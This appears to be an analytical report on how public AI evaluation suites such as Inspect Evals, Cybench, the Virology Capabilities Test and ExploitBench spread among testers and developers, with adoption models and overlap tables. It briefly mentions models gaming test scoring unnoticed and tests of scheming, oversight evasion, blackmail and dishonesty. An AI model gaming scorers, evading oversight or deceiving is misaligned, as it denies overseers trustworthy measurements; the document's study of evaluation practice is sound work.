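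Suppose a small institute has ten working days to test a model, a listed test takes half a day, and an unlisted one takes five days. The institute can run 20 listed tests or two unlisted ones, so an unlisted test would have to be about ten times as informative as a listed one to be worth running instead. Teams can still test for a danger that the registry doesn't cover, but doing so takes much longer. The numbers are invented, and the real ratio varies a lot between tests, but a team with little time will lean towards listed tests whenever the gap is large.

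The registry saves less work than the single command suggests. Six staff members at the UK institute and two at its American counterpart, CAISI, sent Arcadia Impact detailed feedback in September 2025. Users did not fully trust the implementations, so they ran their own quality checks, duplicating some of the work that the registry was supposed to save. They had encountered tests that crashed, badly configured tools, and models that gamed the scoring without anyone noticing. An update to an outside software library had stopped some tests from working. Arcadia Impact was asking for money to fix such problems, so it had a reason to stress them, but a maintainer is unlikely to invent complaints about its own product.

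Some tests also need a lot of disk space. UK AISI's *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), the package's release page, recommends 100 gigabytes of free space for comfortable use. The full data for CyberGym, a collection of tasks based on past flaws in real software, takes up 236 gigabytes, according to Inspect Evals' *CyberGym*, but users can download just a few of the tasks.

Organisations that could write their own tests also draw on the registry. A member of the UK institute's technical staff told Arcadia Impact that CAISI had based its version of Cybench on the public one in Inspect Evals. CAISI also used Inspect's built-in agent when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4. METR's *Running Evaluations*, the manual for its own testing platform, includes a sample configuration that fetches a coding benchmark directly from Inspect Evals. These examples show that the software has spread, but not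 that it changed what these organisations test.

People also run these tests for reasons other than finding dangers. Arcadia Impact reports that they use the collection to check that they have configured a new model correctly, compare agent scaffolds, and make sense of odd results from other tests. A benchmark can also become widely used without being listed. RE-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test are both missing from the June 2026 listing. Their absence probably affects coverage most for small teams, which are least able to set up those two benchmarks themselves.

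### How the maintainers chose and checked tests

UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024 with a few example evaluations. By November 2024, when Allaire published *Announcing Inspect Evals*, these had become a separate project, run with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. The announcement presented dozens of tests, including Cybench and most of the benchmarks that leading developers commonly reported. Allaire argued that organisations had not been sharing their implementations, which led to duplicated work, little peer review and too few tests.

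The collection grew to more than 70 tests by mid-2025, more than 90 by September 2025, and more than 120 by May 2026. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025), written by three of the maintainers after eight months of work, describes how they chose and checked tests. They preferred tests with research citations, a credible source such as a major laboratory, existing results to compare against, and enough difficulty to separate leading models. They also favoured tasks over plain questions and gave some priority to the areas with the fewest tests.

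These are sensible criteria for quality, but they disadvantage tests of newly noticed dangers. Such a test has no citations, probably no earlier results and, if its author is an unknown researcher, no famous source. Giving priority to thinly covered areas helps these tests, but only once somebody has published one for the maintainers to adopt.

Volunteers did much of the work of adapting tests, in groups of five to ten engineers who worked for five weeks under a project manager. They wrote a plan, checked each other's code in pairs, and ran leading models on part of the test to see whether the scores came within 5% of the published ones. Mismatches were fairly common, often because the original paper left out details such as the model's exact settings. Reviewers also read logs to confirm that a leading model or a person could complete the tasks, which catches tests that every model fails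 because of a broken tool.

Cost limited the comparison with published scores. Contributors often ran only 10 to 20% of the samples, or as many as $100 would buy. If a model should score 50% on a 100-question sample, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or five percentage points. If the 5% target also means percentage points, even a perfect copy would miss it about a quarter of the time by chance. A copy with a bug that lowered the model's score by five points could easily pass. The check can find large errors, but it can't reliably find small ones on samples of this size.

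Repeating each question reduces part of that noise, since a model may answer differently the second time. To decide how many repeats are worth paying for, Abbas and colleagues run a model ten times on 100 random questions and compute two quantities. One is E[σᵢ²], the average variance of the scores on a single question, which reflects the model's inconsistency. The other is Var(x̄), the variance between the questions' average scores, which reflects how much harder some questions are than others. The number of repeats, K, is large enough when

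$$\frac{E[\sigma_i^2]}{K} \ll \mathrm{Var}(\bar{x})$$

Suppose the model's inconsistency contributes a variance of 0.10 and differences between questions contribute 0.15. With 100 questions and K runs per question, the standard error of the overall score is √((0.15 + 0.10/K)/100). This is 5.0 percentage points with one run per question and 4.1 with five, and more repeats can't bring it below 3.9. Beyond about five repeats, the money would be better spent on more questions. A benchmark with a fixed set of 39 tasks can't add questions, so some uncertainty about hacking skill in general will remain however often people run it.

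Abbas and colleagues chose to compare models on answers produced without special prompts or scaffolds. This keeps the conditions the same for every model, though they concede that a plain prompt may suit some models better than others. But a low score obtained this way is weaker evidence of safety than one obtained after weeks of elicitation.

The same paper warns that a central collection can lead to "evaluation monocultures" that miss important capabilities, and that errors in one implementation can spread through the research community. The errors are easier to fix than the gaps in coverage, because a user who reads the logs may notice a broken scorer but won't learn from them which capabilities nobody tested.

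### From one repository to a register

By 2026 the collection had become hard to maintain. The tests shared one software package, so an update that one test needed could break another. The maintainers also lacked the time to review every submission thoroughly. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact had asked for funding for the equivalent of three full-time people, up from one and a half, but budget cuts had left it with 1.2.

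On 8 May 2026 Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new tests. An author now keeps the code in a public repository and submits a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals' *About the Register* sets out four requirements for the author's repository:

- It lists Inspect among the software it depends on.
- It marks each task with Inspect's label for tasks, so that the `inspect eval` command can find it.
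- It includes a standard Python file that tells a computer how to install it.
- It fixes the versions of any outside files that the test downloads.

The register's user guide lists only the first three of these. Each entry also points to one exact version of the author's code, so later edits don't reach users until someone updates the entry.

Some checks can still block an entry. Automatic checks confirm that the submission has the right format, that the repository is public, that the stated version exists and that the name is not taken. Anthropic's model Claude then reviews the code to check that the tasks exist and have a dataset and a scorer, that the description matches what the code does, and that nothing in the code steals passwords or runs a model's programs unprotected. A human maintainer can overrule Claude's objections.

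Other checks only inform users. The maintainers' guidelines on validity, scoring and scope used to be conditions of acceptance but are now advice. Inspect Evals plans to show how well each entry follows them so that users can decide how much that matters to them. A warning that an entry resembles an existing test doesn't block the entry, and a change to an entry's reported results doesn't by itself trigger a new review by Claude. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* says the old code-quality standards are no longer enforced and recommends them for self-review.

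The new system should widen the choice of tests. A biologist who has written a test for a neglected danger can list it without citations or earlier results, and without waiting for a maintainer to find time. Installing each test separately also prevents it from breaking the others. Users do a little more work, because they have to copy the author's repository and install its software before running a registered test.

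The main loss under the register is evidence that a score means what it appears to mean. If a registered hacking test's scorer looked for the flag in the wrong place, every model would score zero. The old process required someone to read the logs and investigate, but under the new one the test might pass every blocking check, since it runs and has a dataset and a scorer. A tester in a hurry could take the zeros as good news. The danger is greater for obscure tests that nobody else has run than for Cybench, where a strange result would surprise people who have seen other scores.

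The maintainers may add minimum standards later. The older code has become less open to outsiders. By November 2026, Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, was maintaining Inspect Evals and accepting code changes only from contributors it had approved in advance. Anyone else can report faults and upload logs that demonstrate them.

### What the listing contains

UK AISI's *Evals*, the listing on Inspect's website, had 222 entries in June 2026. Of these, 129 came from Inspect Evals and 93 from Inspect Harbor, a package that lets Inspect run tests written for another framework, Harbor. The table counts each entry once, under the heading where it appears.

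| Category | Inspect Evals | Inspect Harbor | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 18 | 54 | 72 |
| Reasoning | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Safeguards | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Science | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Knowledge | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Assistants | 9 | 5 | 14 |
| Cybersecurity | 13 | 1 | 14 |
| Professional | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Mathematics | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| Multimodal (images and text) | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Scheming | 6 | 0 | 6 |
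| Law | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **129** | **93** | **222** |

Most entries in the listing measure ordinary usefulness. Coding alone accounts for almost a third of the listing, largely because of Harbor. Cybersecurity and scheming, the two categories closest to dangerous capabilities, contain 19 of the 129 Inspect Evals entries, or about 15%. The safeguards category is as large as any other in Inspect Evals, but most of its tests measure behaviour, such as whether a model refuses a harmful request or follows instructions hidden in a web page.

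The categories don't match the threats in company safety policies. There is no heading for biological weapons; WMDP appears under safeguards and LAB-Bench under science. Tests relevant to automating AI research, such as MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) and PaperBench (reproducing published research), appear under coding. Counting only the obvious headings would therefore underestimate the number of dangerous-capability tests.

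Even a category with many entries can be narrow. Of the 13 cybersecurity entries in Inspect Evals, seven have an agent work in a sandbox, and in four of those the agent must find a flag. Google DeepMind designed three of the six scheming entries, those on self-proliferation, reasoning about one's own situation and evading oversight. A tester who ran all six would rely on one developer's ideas for half of the results.

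The number of entries does not measure depth or use. The listing doesn't show how often people run each test. It includes some benchmarks twice, once from each package, and has five entries for a single coding collection, each covering a different programming language. Sample counts are also a poor guide. CyberGym has 6,028 samples, four for each of its 1,507 underlying cases, while the listing shows only one for a well-known test of whether a model will resort to blackmail. None of the entries visibly came through the new register, which was then about a month old, so the listing mostly reflects what the maintainers had selected under the old rules.

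### HELM and lm-evaluation-harness

In 2022, researchers at Stanford University introduced HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), an open-source project older than Inspect Evals. Besides distributing software, they choose a set of tests, run many models on it under the same conditions and publish the results. Readers can compare scores without running anything, but only for the tests and models the Stanford team picked. Inspect Evals leaves most of the running to its users, so their scores depend more on their own settings.

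The nonprofit research group EleutherAI maintains lm-evaluation-harness, which resembles Inspect Evals more closely. It is also a collection of ready-made tests that anyone can run with a command. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, used it to rank open models on a public leaderboard. The harness's main strength is academic question sets. It can score a multiple-choice question by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each option, as Li and colleagues did for WMDP. The version of WMDP in Inspect Evals has the model write an answer instead.

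Inspect is better suited to tests in which a model has to act, because it includes agents and sandboxes as standard. The choice of harness therefore affects which tests are easy to add, even before anyone looks through a registry. A team that already uses lm-evaluation-harness can add another set of biology questions with little work, but to add Cybench it would have to build a sandbox and an agent, or learn to use a second harness.

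## How a public suite becomes the default choice

A team might try a suite once because it comes as a ready-made package. Organisations in different countries settle on the same suite, and keep reporting it after better tests exist, because other organisations are doing the same, a pattern that usually begins with timing.

When people start to worry about a new danger, testers want a measurement within weeks, but a good test takes months to write. They therefore start with a suite that already exists, even if it was built for another purpose. LAB-Bench, for example, was already available when developers needed a test of biological risk.

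A prominent user then lends the suite credibility. Few readers of a system card can judge whether 40 hacking puzzles are well chosen, but they can see that a government institute or a leading developer thought them worth running. They may take this as a recommendation even if the user chose the suite only because it was the best available at the time.

The more evaluators use a suite, the easier its scores are to interpret. A score of 40% means little on its own, but comparing it with ten other models' scores on the same test shows roughly where the new model stands. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written by a group of government testing bodies for outside evaluators, lists earlier reported results among the practical reasons to pick a benchmark. This is sensible advice for any one evaluator, but if all of them follow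 it, a suite can become more popular simply because it is already popular.

Eventually, a developer that drops a benchmark has to explain why. If its last four system cards included a Cybench score and the fifth does not, readers may suspect that the model did alarmingly well. The developer can write a paragraph about why the test is no longer useful, or it can rerun the test in half a day. This step is the hardest to document because developers rarely explain why they kept a test.

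### A small model of the choice

Suppose that ten organisations each have time for one hacking test. Each can write its own, which fits its concerns well and gives information worth 10 points, but costs 3 points of staff time. Or it can run a shared suite, which fits less well (6 points) and costs only 1. The shared suite also gains half a point for every other organisation that uses it, because the score becomes easier to compare. With *n* other users, the two options are worth

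$$\text{own test} = 10 - 3 = 7 \qquad \text{shared suite} = 6 - 1 + 0.5n = 5 + 0.5n$$

| Other organisations using the suite | Value of the shared suite | Value of an own test | Better choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 5 | 7 | Own test |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | Own test |
| 4 | 7 | 7 | Either |
| 5 | 7.5 | 7 | Shared suite |
| 9 | 9.5 | 7 | Shared suite |

An organisation does better to join the suite if more than four others use it, and to write its own test if fewer than four do. Universal adoption and no adoption are therefore both stable. If nobody uses the suite, nobody wants to start, and if everybody uses it, anyone who leaves for a better-fitting test of their own loses 2.5 points.

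The suite can get past the tipping point if some organisations are bad at writing tests. Say that the effort of writing a test takes 6 points off its value for a small nonprofit, instead of 3. Its own test is then worth only 4, so it adopts the shared suite even if nobody else does. If three of the ten organisations are like this, adoption stops at three, because the other seven value the suite at 6.5 and their own tests at 7. If five are, the other five value the suite at 7.5 and they all join. If a registry made the suite easier to run, so that the effort took only half a point off its value, four such organisations would be enough.

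Now suppose everyone uses the suite and somebody publishes a better one that costs the same to run but gives information worth 8 points instead of 6. If all ten organisations moved together, each would go from 9.5 points to 11.5. But the first to move alone would drop to 7. The second would lose 1.5 points by moving and the third would lose half a point, so the fourth would be the first to gain. Unless three organisations accept a loss or several agree to move at once, they will all keep using the worse suite.

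A public suite can become the default through what economists call lock-in. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), W. Brian Arthur showed that when technologies become more attractive as more people adopt them, small early accidents can decide which one wins, and the winner may not be the best. But in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found only weak evidence that its rival was better. Likewise, the survival of an old benchmark suite is evidence of lock-in only if a better one was available.

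Lock-in should also be weaker for tests than for keyboards, because a tester can run two suites. In the example, an organisation with time for both could keep the old suite for comparison and add the new one for its better information. It would get 8 + 4.5 − 2 = 10.5 points, more than the 9.5 from the old suite alone, even if no one else had adopted the new one. Once enough organisations had done this, they could all drop the old suite and lose little. Lock-in therefore mainly affects organisations with too little time to run both.

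The points are invented. They measure only each organisation's own gain and leave out what the public loses when all the organisations share the same blind spots.

### Dataset concentration in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers faced a similar choice long before anyone tested models for dangerous capabilities. To show that a method works, they need a dataset on which others have published results. *Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) measured how far this had narrowed the range of datasets researchers used. The study used records from Papers With Code, a website that linked research papers to their datasets, to track dataset use within separate research tasks from 2015 to 2020.

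Their main measure was the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally often and close to 1 if they use one dataset for almost everything. Within research tasks, use became concentrated on fewer datasets over the period. Researchers also borrowed heavily from other tasks, so a dataset made for one purpose often became the benchmark for another, as LAB-Bench did. Language research was a partial exception, since its tasks relied more on datasets made for them.

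Dataset use was even more concentrated by institution. Twelve institutions, mostly elite and Western, had introduced the datasets that accounted for more than half of all recorded uses. The Gini coefficient across institutions rose to over 0.8.

Later work suggests that most researchers kept choosing familiar benchmarks even though others kept producing new ones. In *Mapping Global Dynamics of Benchmark Creation and Saturation in Artificial Intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected data on 3,765 vision and language benchmarks and found that many never came into wide use. In *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), Dehghani, Tay and colleagues showed that picking different tasks from common benchmarks can change which method appears to be the best.

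This history makes convergence in safety testing more plausible, but the incentives differ. Academics have to beat a published record to get a paper accepted, so leaving the standard dataset makes their work harder to publish. A government institute that wants to know whether a model can attack a power company has no record to beat, and it loses nothing by keeping its own tests private. Institutes are therefore likely to converge on shared tests less than academics do, and the early history of Cybench partly supports this.

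### Cybench from 2024 to 2026

Zhang and colleagues released Cybench in August 2024. According to its website, Cybench can be used to track how good models become at breaking into systems and to help other researchers assess risks in their own work. In November 2024, the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called, and its British counterpart published a joint test that used Cybench to evaluate an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

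The US institute's half of that test used public suites throughout: Cybench for hacking, LAB-Bench for biology, MLAgentBench for AI development and HarmBench for the model's safeguards. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) explain that LAB-Bench was attractive partly because its creators had already collected scores from human experts, which a new test would have lacked.

The British institute used 47 hacking tasks of its own selection instead of Cybench. Specialists had written 32 of them privately, and the other 15 came from a public competition. According to the joint report, the public tasks showed how human competitors had done, while the private ones could represent specific ways of misusing a model. The new Claude solved 32.5% of Cybench within ten attempts per task. With the same number of attempts, it solved 90% of the British tasks rated suitable for a technical non-expert and 36% of those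 rated suitable for an apprentice. Readers got two measures of the model's hacking ability but could not check one against the other.

This fits the adoption model fairly well. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* traces the institute's work on hacking tests back to 2023, so by late 2024 it had many of its own. In the model, an organisation that has already spent 3 points on its own test has a test worth 10, and would not prefer the shared suite even if nine others used it. The UK institute still helped Cybench spread through its software. When the Americans tested OpenAI's o1 the next month, they had rebuilt Cybench to use agents based on Inspect, the British harness, and had fixed bugs in some of the tasks.

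The second American test also shows the work an institution puts into a suite after choosing it. Besides the repairs, US AISI and UK AISI report that specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the transcripts and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were. After that, using Cybench on the next model would have taken much less work than starting again with another suite. In this test, the o1 model solved 45% of the tasks within ten attempts, against 35% for the best earlier model tested.

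Princeton HAL, a university leaderboard for AI agents, later added Cybench, and xAI, the developer of Grok, listed it among its standard tests. By 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* had called it "widely-used". Anthropic also reports Cybench results. According to a summary of those results on Hugo Bowne's website, the company runs 35 of the 40 tasks because of limits in its computing set-up.

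These users report scores under the same suite name, but they don't measure the same thing. The US institute's headline figure counts a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, while Anthropic averages the success rate of single attempts. In the same o1 runs that gave 45% by the ten-attempt rule, the average attempt succeeded 35% of the time. The US institute's 45% can't be compared directly with an Anthropic score, because both the scoring rules and the sets of tasks differ. Comparability is the main reason to join a popular suite, but users get it only if they all follow the same procedure.

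Anthropic kept running Cybench after the suite could no longer distinguish the company's best models. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of the tasks in an average attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved all of them every time. Anthropic ran the suite again on its next flagship, Claude Mythos Preview, and again got 100%, with ten attempts at each task instead of 30. This run could not have shown that Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6, but it probably took little compute and may have reassured readers who were used to seeing a Cybench score.

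Cybench's contents barely changed in that time. Zhang and colleagues had designed it to grow as people added tasks, but it still had 40 when Anthropic tested Mythos Preview. Adding harder tasks would have made it more useful for testing new models, but new scores would no longer have been comparable with old ones. Switching to another suite has the same drawback, so a popular suite is hard to improve or leave.

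### How official use hardens a habit

CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models keep a suite in use beyond a single round of testing, because each evaluation compares a new model with earlier ones, and this is much easier if the tests stay the same. In September 2025, CAISI tested three DeepSeek models and four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes these benchmarks as a mixture of public tests and private ones built with universities and other agencies. Two months later, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to be only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

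By July 2026, however, CAISI had mostly stopped using Cybench. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) lists it as a "historical" benchmark and reports current scores on two other public suites: ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, and CTF-Archive, which CAISI developed from an Arizona State University training site. The chart of hacking ability over time still includes Cybench results.

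CAISI makes that chart with item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model. On its scale, a rise of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has a 50% chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher has a 91% chance (odds of 10 to 1). Not every model has to attempt every task. If some models have taken both Cybench and ExploitBench, their results link the two, so CAISI can place a 2024 model and a 2026 model on the same scale even though they took different tests.

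Such a scale reduces lock-in considerably, because a tester can switch to a better suite and keep its trend line. The first organisation to move therefore loses less than in the adoption model. But the line then depends on how well the linked suites measure the same ability, and on how many tasks each model has attempted. For Moonshot's Kimi K3, the institutes estimated overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone, a suite whose 41 tasks all concern flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says this estimate is less certain than the others, and reports a separate test in which the model attacked a simulated company network.

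The Kimi K3 assessment also shows a change since 2024. The British and American institutes published a shared result on a public hacking suite, ExploitBench, which they called "a leading benchmark". Neither institute told anyone else to use it, but developers who want their results to be comparable with those in an official chart now have a reason to run it, just as they once had a reason to run Cybench.

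Governments have also practised testing together on a larger scale, through the International Network's joint exercises in November 2024 and February 2025 and a third on AI agents. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes the third, in which Singapore's institute led work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the UK's led work on hacking. The participants took tasks from several public benchmarks and focused on how to test agents properly, rather than on how well particular models did. They didn't endorse any suite for general use, but staff from nine governments and public bodies learned to run the same tasks, which makes those tasks easier to choose next time.

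The US government may now help make a benchmark a default from its release. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risk from models in chemistry. DualChem had an official partner when it was released, whereas Cybench had no official user until three months after its release.

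### Thresholds tied to named benchmarks

A suite would be hardest to replace if a company's safety policy required models to score below a set threshold on it before release, because changing the test would then mean changing the policy. xAI (2025) came closest to this in February 2025, when it proposed thresholds on named public suites in a draft framework. Its example values were 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test and 65% on the biology part of WMDP.

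The draft gave those thresholds only as placeholders, and they would have been hard to meet. It reported that the best models of January 2025 already scored 35.4% on the virology test and that GPT-4 scored 82.2% on WMDP's biology questions. A leading model could have met the thresholds only by knowing less than its rivals or by refusing to answer.

xAI never adopted them in that form. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated December, names four public suites that the company uses to measure dangerous capabilities: the Virology Capabilities Test, WMDP, Cybench and BioLP-bench, in which a model must find the mistake in a laboratory procedure. It sets no threshold on any of them. Its numerical limits apply to how a model behaves. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, and must be dishonest less than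 half the time on MASK, a public test that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure.

The MASK limit shows the risk of basing a rule on a test because the test is available. The limit had already appeared in xAI's August 2025 framework as a safeguard against losing control of a model. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a capable model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model could answer MASK's questions honestly and still be dangerous when it acts on its own for days, so meeting the threshold, however precise, does not rule out that danger.

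The current version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, names no benchmark and gives no numerical threshold. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it says only that the company "may utilize public and internal benchmarks". xAI can now replace an outdated suite without amending its policy, but outsiders can no longer tell from the policy which tests its models have to pass. The clearest example of a company tying its decisions to named tests lasted less than a year and a half, and it never included a binding limit on a dangerous-capability suite.

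METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* is a template for developers whose models are behind the leading ones. A model stays below the template's general capability threshold only if it scores lower than a stated figure on every benchmark in a list. Developers may include Cybench in the list but don't have to, so only those that adopt the template and include Cybench would bind themselves to the Cybench figure.

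The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

### What the EU Code and official guidance require

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to state-of-the-art evaluations of serious risks. The code lists benchmarks as one possible method, along with red-teaming, human uplift studies, simulations and others. It permits suites such as Cybench and WMDP but does not name or recommend any.

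As the International Network notes, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to show internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation has internal validity if its result is not an accident of the set-up, and external validity if the result holds outside the test. Public suites make results easy to reproduce but are weaker on external validity, as the differences between Cybench's puzzles and real networks suggest. A signatory could reasonably use a public suite to show reproducibility and a private, more realistic test to show external validity.

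The network's own advice is voluntary and requires no particular suite, but it favours existing tests more openly. It tells evaluators to start with a survey of public benchmarks and mentions that Inspect and Moonshot, a Singaporean testing toolkit, include many of them. It also tells them to write down what each benchmark claims to measure, inspect its questions where possible and check that it is not too easy. It warns that automatic marking encourages people to measure whatever a machine can score. An evaluator in a hurry might stop at the survey and skip the rest of the advice, which might well have led them to reject the most popular suite.

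NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers much of the same ground. CAISI published it for comment on 30 January 2026. Its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, presents the practices as voluntary and names no suite. It says automated benchmarks may be especially useful to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. In the adoption model, these are the organisations that adopt the shared suite even when nobody else has.

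ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes an August draft from NIST that sets out a four-stage method for building evaluations around an organisation's own aims, as an alternative to "one-size-fits-all tests". The method makes custom tests somewhat easier to design, but an organisation would still have to find experts, such as virologists or professional hackers, to write the tasks.

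## How much the tests of different organisations overlap

Shared suites do not seem to decide what developers look for in most areas, since developers' system cards list much the same tests only in biology. There, most developers that report any tests use some form of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Developers have few tests of hacking or AI research in common, and hardly any tests of scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people who train and oversee it.

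### What eight developers reported in November 2025

In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, compared the tests that eight developers had reported for their leading models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all used a version of the VCT. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used parts of LAB-Bench, and Google DeepMind and xAI used WMDP. The other four developers, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (the Beijing company behind the GLM models), named no biology benchmark.

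Only Anthropic and xAI reported Cybench. OpenAI and Google used other capture-the-flag exercises, and all except xAI also ran more realistic tests. Anthropic had its model attack simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, and OpenAI ran five similar scenarios. Google used eight challenges on skills such as reconnaissance and operational security (avoiding detection). The three imaginary teams that run only Cybench therefore don't represent the three largest testing programmes well.

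Public suites give a better picture of xAI's testing. Every biology and hacking test that the comparison names for xAI came from a public suite: WMDP, the VCT, BioLP-bench or Cybench. When a developer runs few tests of its own, the people who wrote the public ones decide most of what it tests for.

For AI research, only Google reported results from RE-Bench, and it ran five of the seven environments because the other two need internet access. Anthropic and OpenAI both used SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real faults in open-source software. It was designed to measure coding skill, so developers were again using an ordinary benchmark to test for dangerous capabilities, as they did with LAB-Bench.

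Four developers reported tests related to scheming, but they had no suite in common. Google's tests of stealth and situational awareness (for instance, whether a model can work out that it is an AI being tested) are public and available ready-made in Inspect Evals. Yet the comparison lists nobody else as using them, so developers do not always adopt a test just because it is free and ready to use.

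### What changed by September 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) repeats the comparison using evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table below updates it with the cards that Anthropic and OpenAI published in September. OpenAI's entries for AI research and scheming still come from its earlier card for GPT-5.5.

| Developer and model | Biology and chemistry | Hacking | AI research | Scheming |
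|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5.1 | VCT, Dyno virus-shell test, others | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox test | Own measures | MASK, SHADE-Arena, LinuxArena, own audits |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | VCT, ProtocolQA (from LAB-Bench), Dyno virus-shell test, others | ExploitBench, ExploitGym | MLE-bench, own tests | Own tests, tests by Apollo Research |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | VCT, LAB-Bench, own questions | Own "key skills" challenges | RE-Bench (five of seven tasks) | Own stealth and situational awareness tests |
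| Meta, Muse Spark | Tests described, suites not named | Cybench, others | MLE-bench, AIRS-Bench | Tests described, suites not named |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | VCT (text only), WMDP, others | Cybench, WMDP | None reported | MASK, sycophancy test |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | None reported | None reported as a risk test | None reported | None reported |
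| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

The 2026 index also covers a ninth developer, the French company Mistral, which reported nothing on any of these subjects. The September entries are slightly out of date, because Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* refers to a newer card for that model.

In biology, the VCT kept all four of its users, while the other two suites each lost one. Google no longer lists WMDP, which fell from two users to one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 does not list LAB-Bench among its biological risk tests. That leaves LAB-Bench with two users instead of three, or still three if xAI's newer tests of genetic cloning and reading scientific papers come from it, as their subjects suggest.

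Anthropic and OpenAI also report what seems to be the same new test, from the gene-therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes giving the model data on 5,000 variants of a virus's protein shell and having it predict how well 1,100 others will package genetic material. Astra's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, compared with 0.288 for a simple baseline. OpenAI's provisional threshold for concern is 0.600. The two companies appear to have got the test from the same supplier, so two system cards can share a test that wasn't downloaded from a public source.

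Meta has adopted the hacking suite Cybench, which Anthropic has dropped. Anthropic still ran it on Claude Opus 4.7, which solved 96% of the tasks in an average attempt, but the September card reports ExploitBench, ExploitGym and two other tests instead. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score on ExploitBench as 100%, and Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* gives its score on ExploitGym as 42.4%. Anthropic and OpenAI now have two named hacking suites in common, up from none in November 2025. Cybench is now the suite that Meta and xAI share.

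Anthropic and OpenAI no longer use SWE-bench Verified in their tests for AI research. OpenAI and Meta now both use MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, and Google is still the only one using RE-Bench.

The only overlap in tests for scheming is MASK, a public honesty test that Anthropic and xAI both report. This is weak evidence that the two companies are converging on how they test for scheming, because a model can lie under pressure without pursuing a hidden aim.

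The 2026 index also lists tests of manipulation, and these do not overlap between developers. Anthropic had its model run simulated influence campaigns, one to suppress votes and one to stir up domestic divisions. Google measured how far conversations with Gemini changed the beliefs of human participants.

### Overlap by subject

A simple measure of overlap is the share of developer pairs that have at least one suite in common. If *n* developers report tests in a subject, they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so

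$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{pairs with a suite in common}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four developers form six pairs. In November 2025 all six pairs shared the VCT, so the overlap in biology was 100%. In hacking, only Anthropic and xAI shared a suite, so the overlap was one pair in six, or 17%. The table leaves out developers that disclosed no recognisable tests.

| Subject | Developers, November 2025 | Overlap, November 2025 | Developers, September 2026 | Overlap, September 2026 |
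|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biology and chemistry | 4 | 6 of 6 pairs (100%) | 5 | At least 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Hacking | 4 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 5 | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| AI research | 3 | 1 of 3 (33%) | 4 | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Scheming | 4 | 0 of 6 (0%) | 5 | At least 1 of 10 (10%) |

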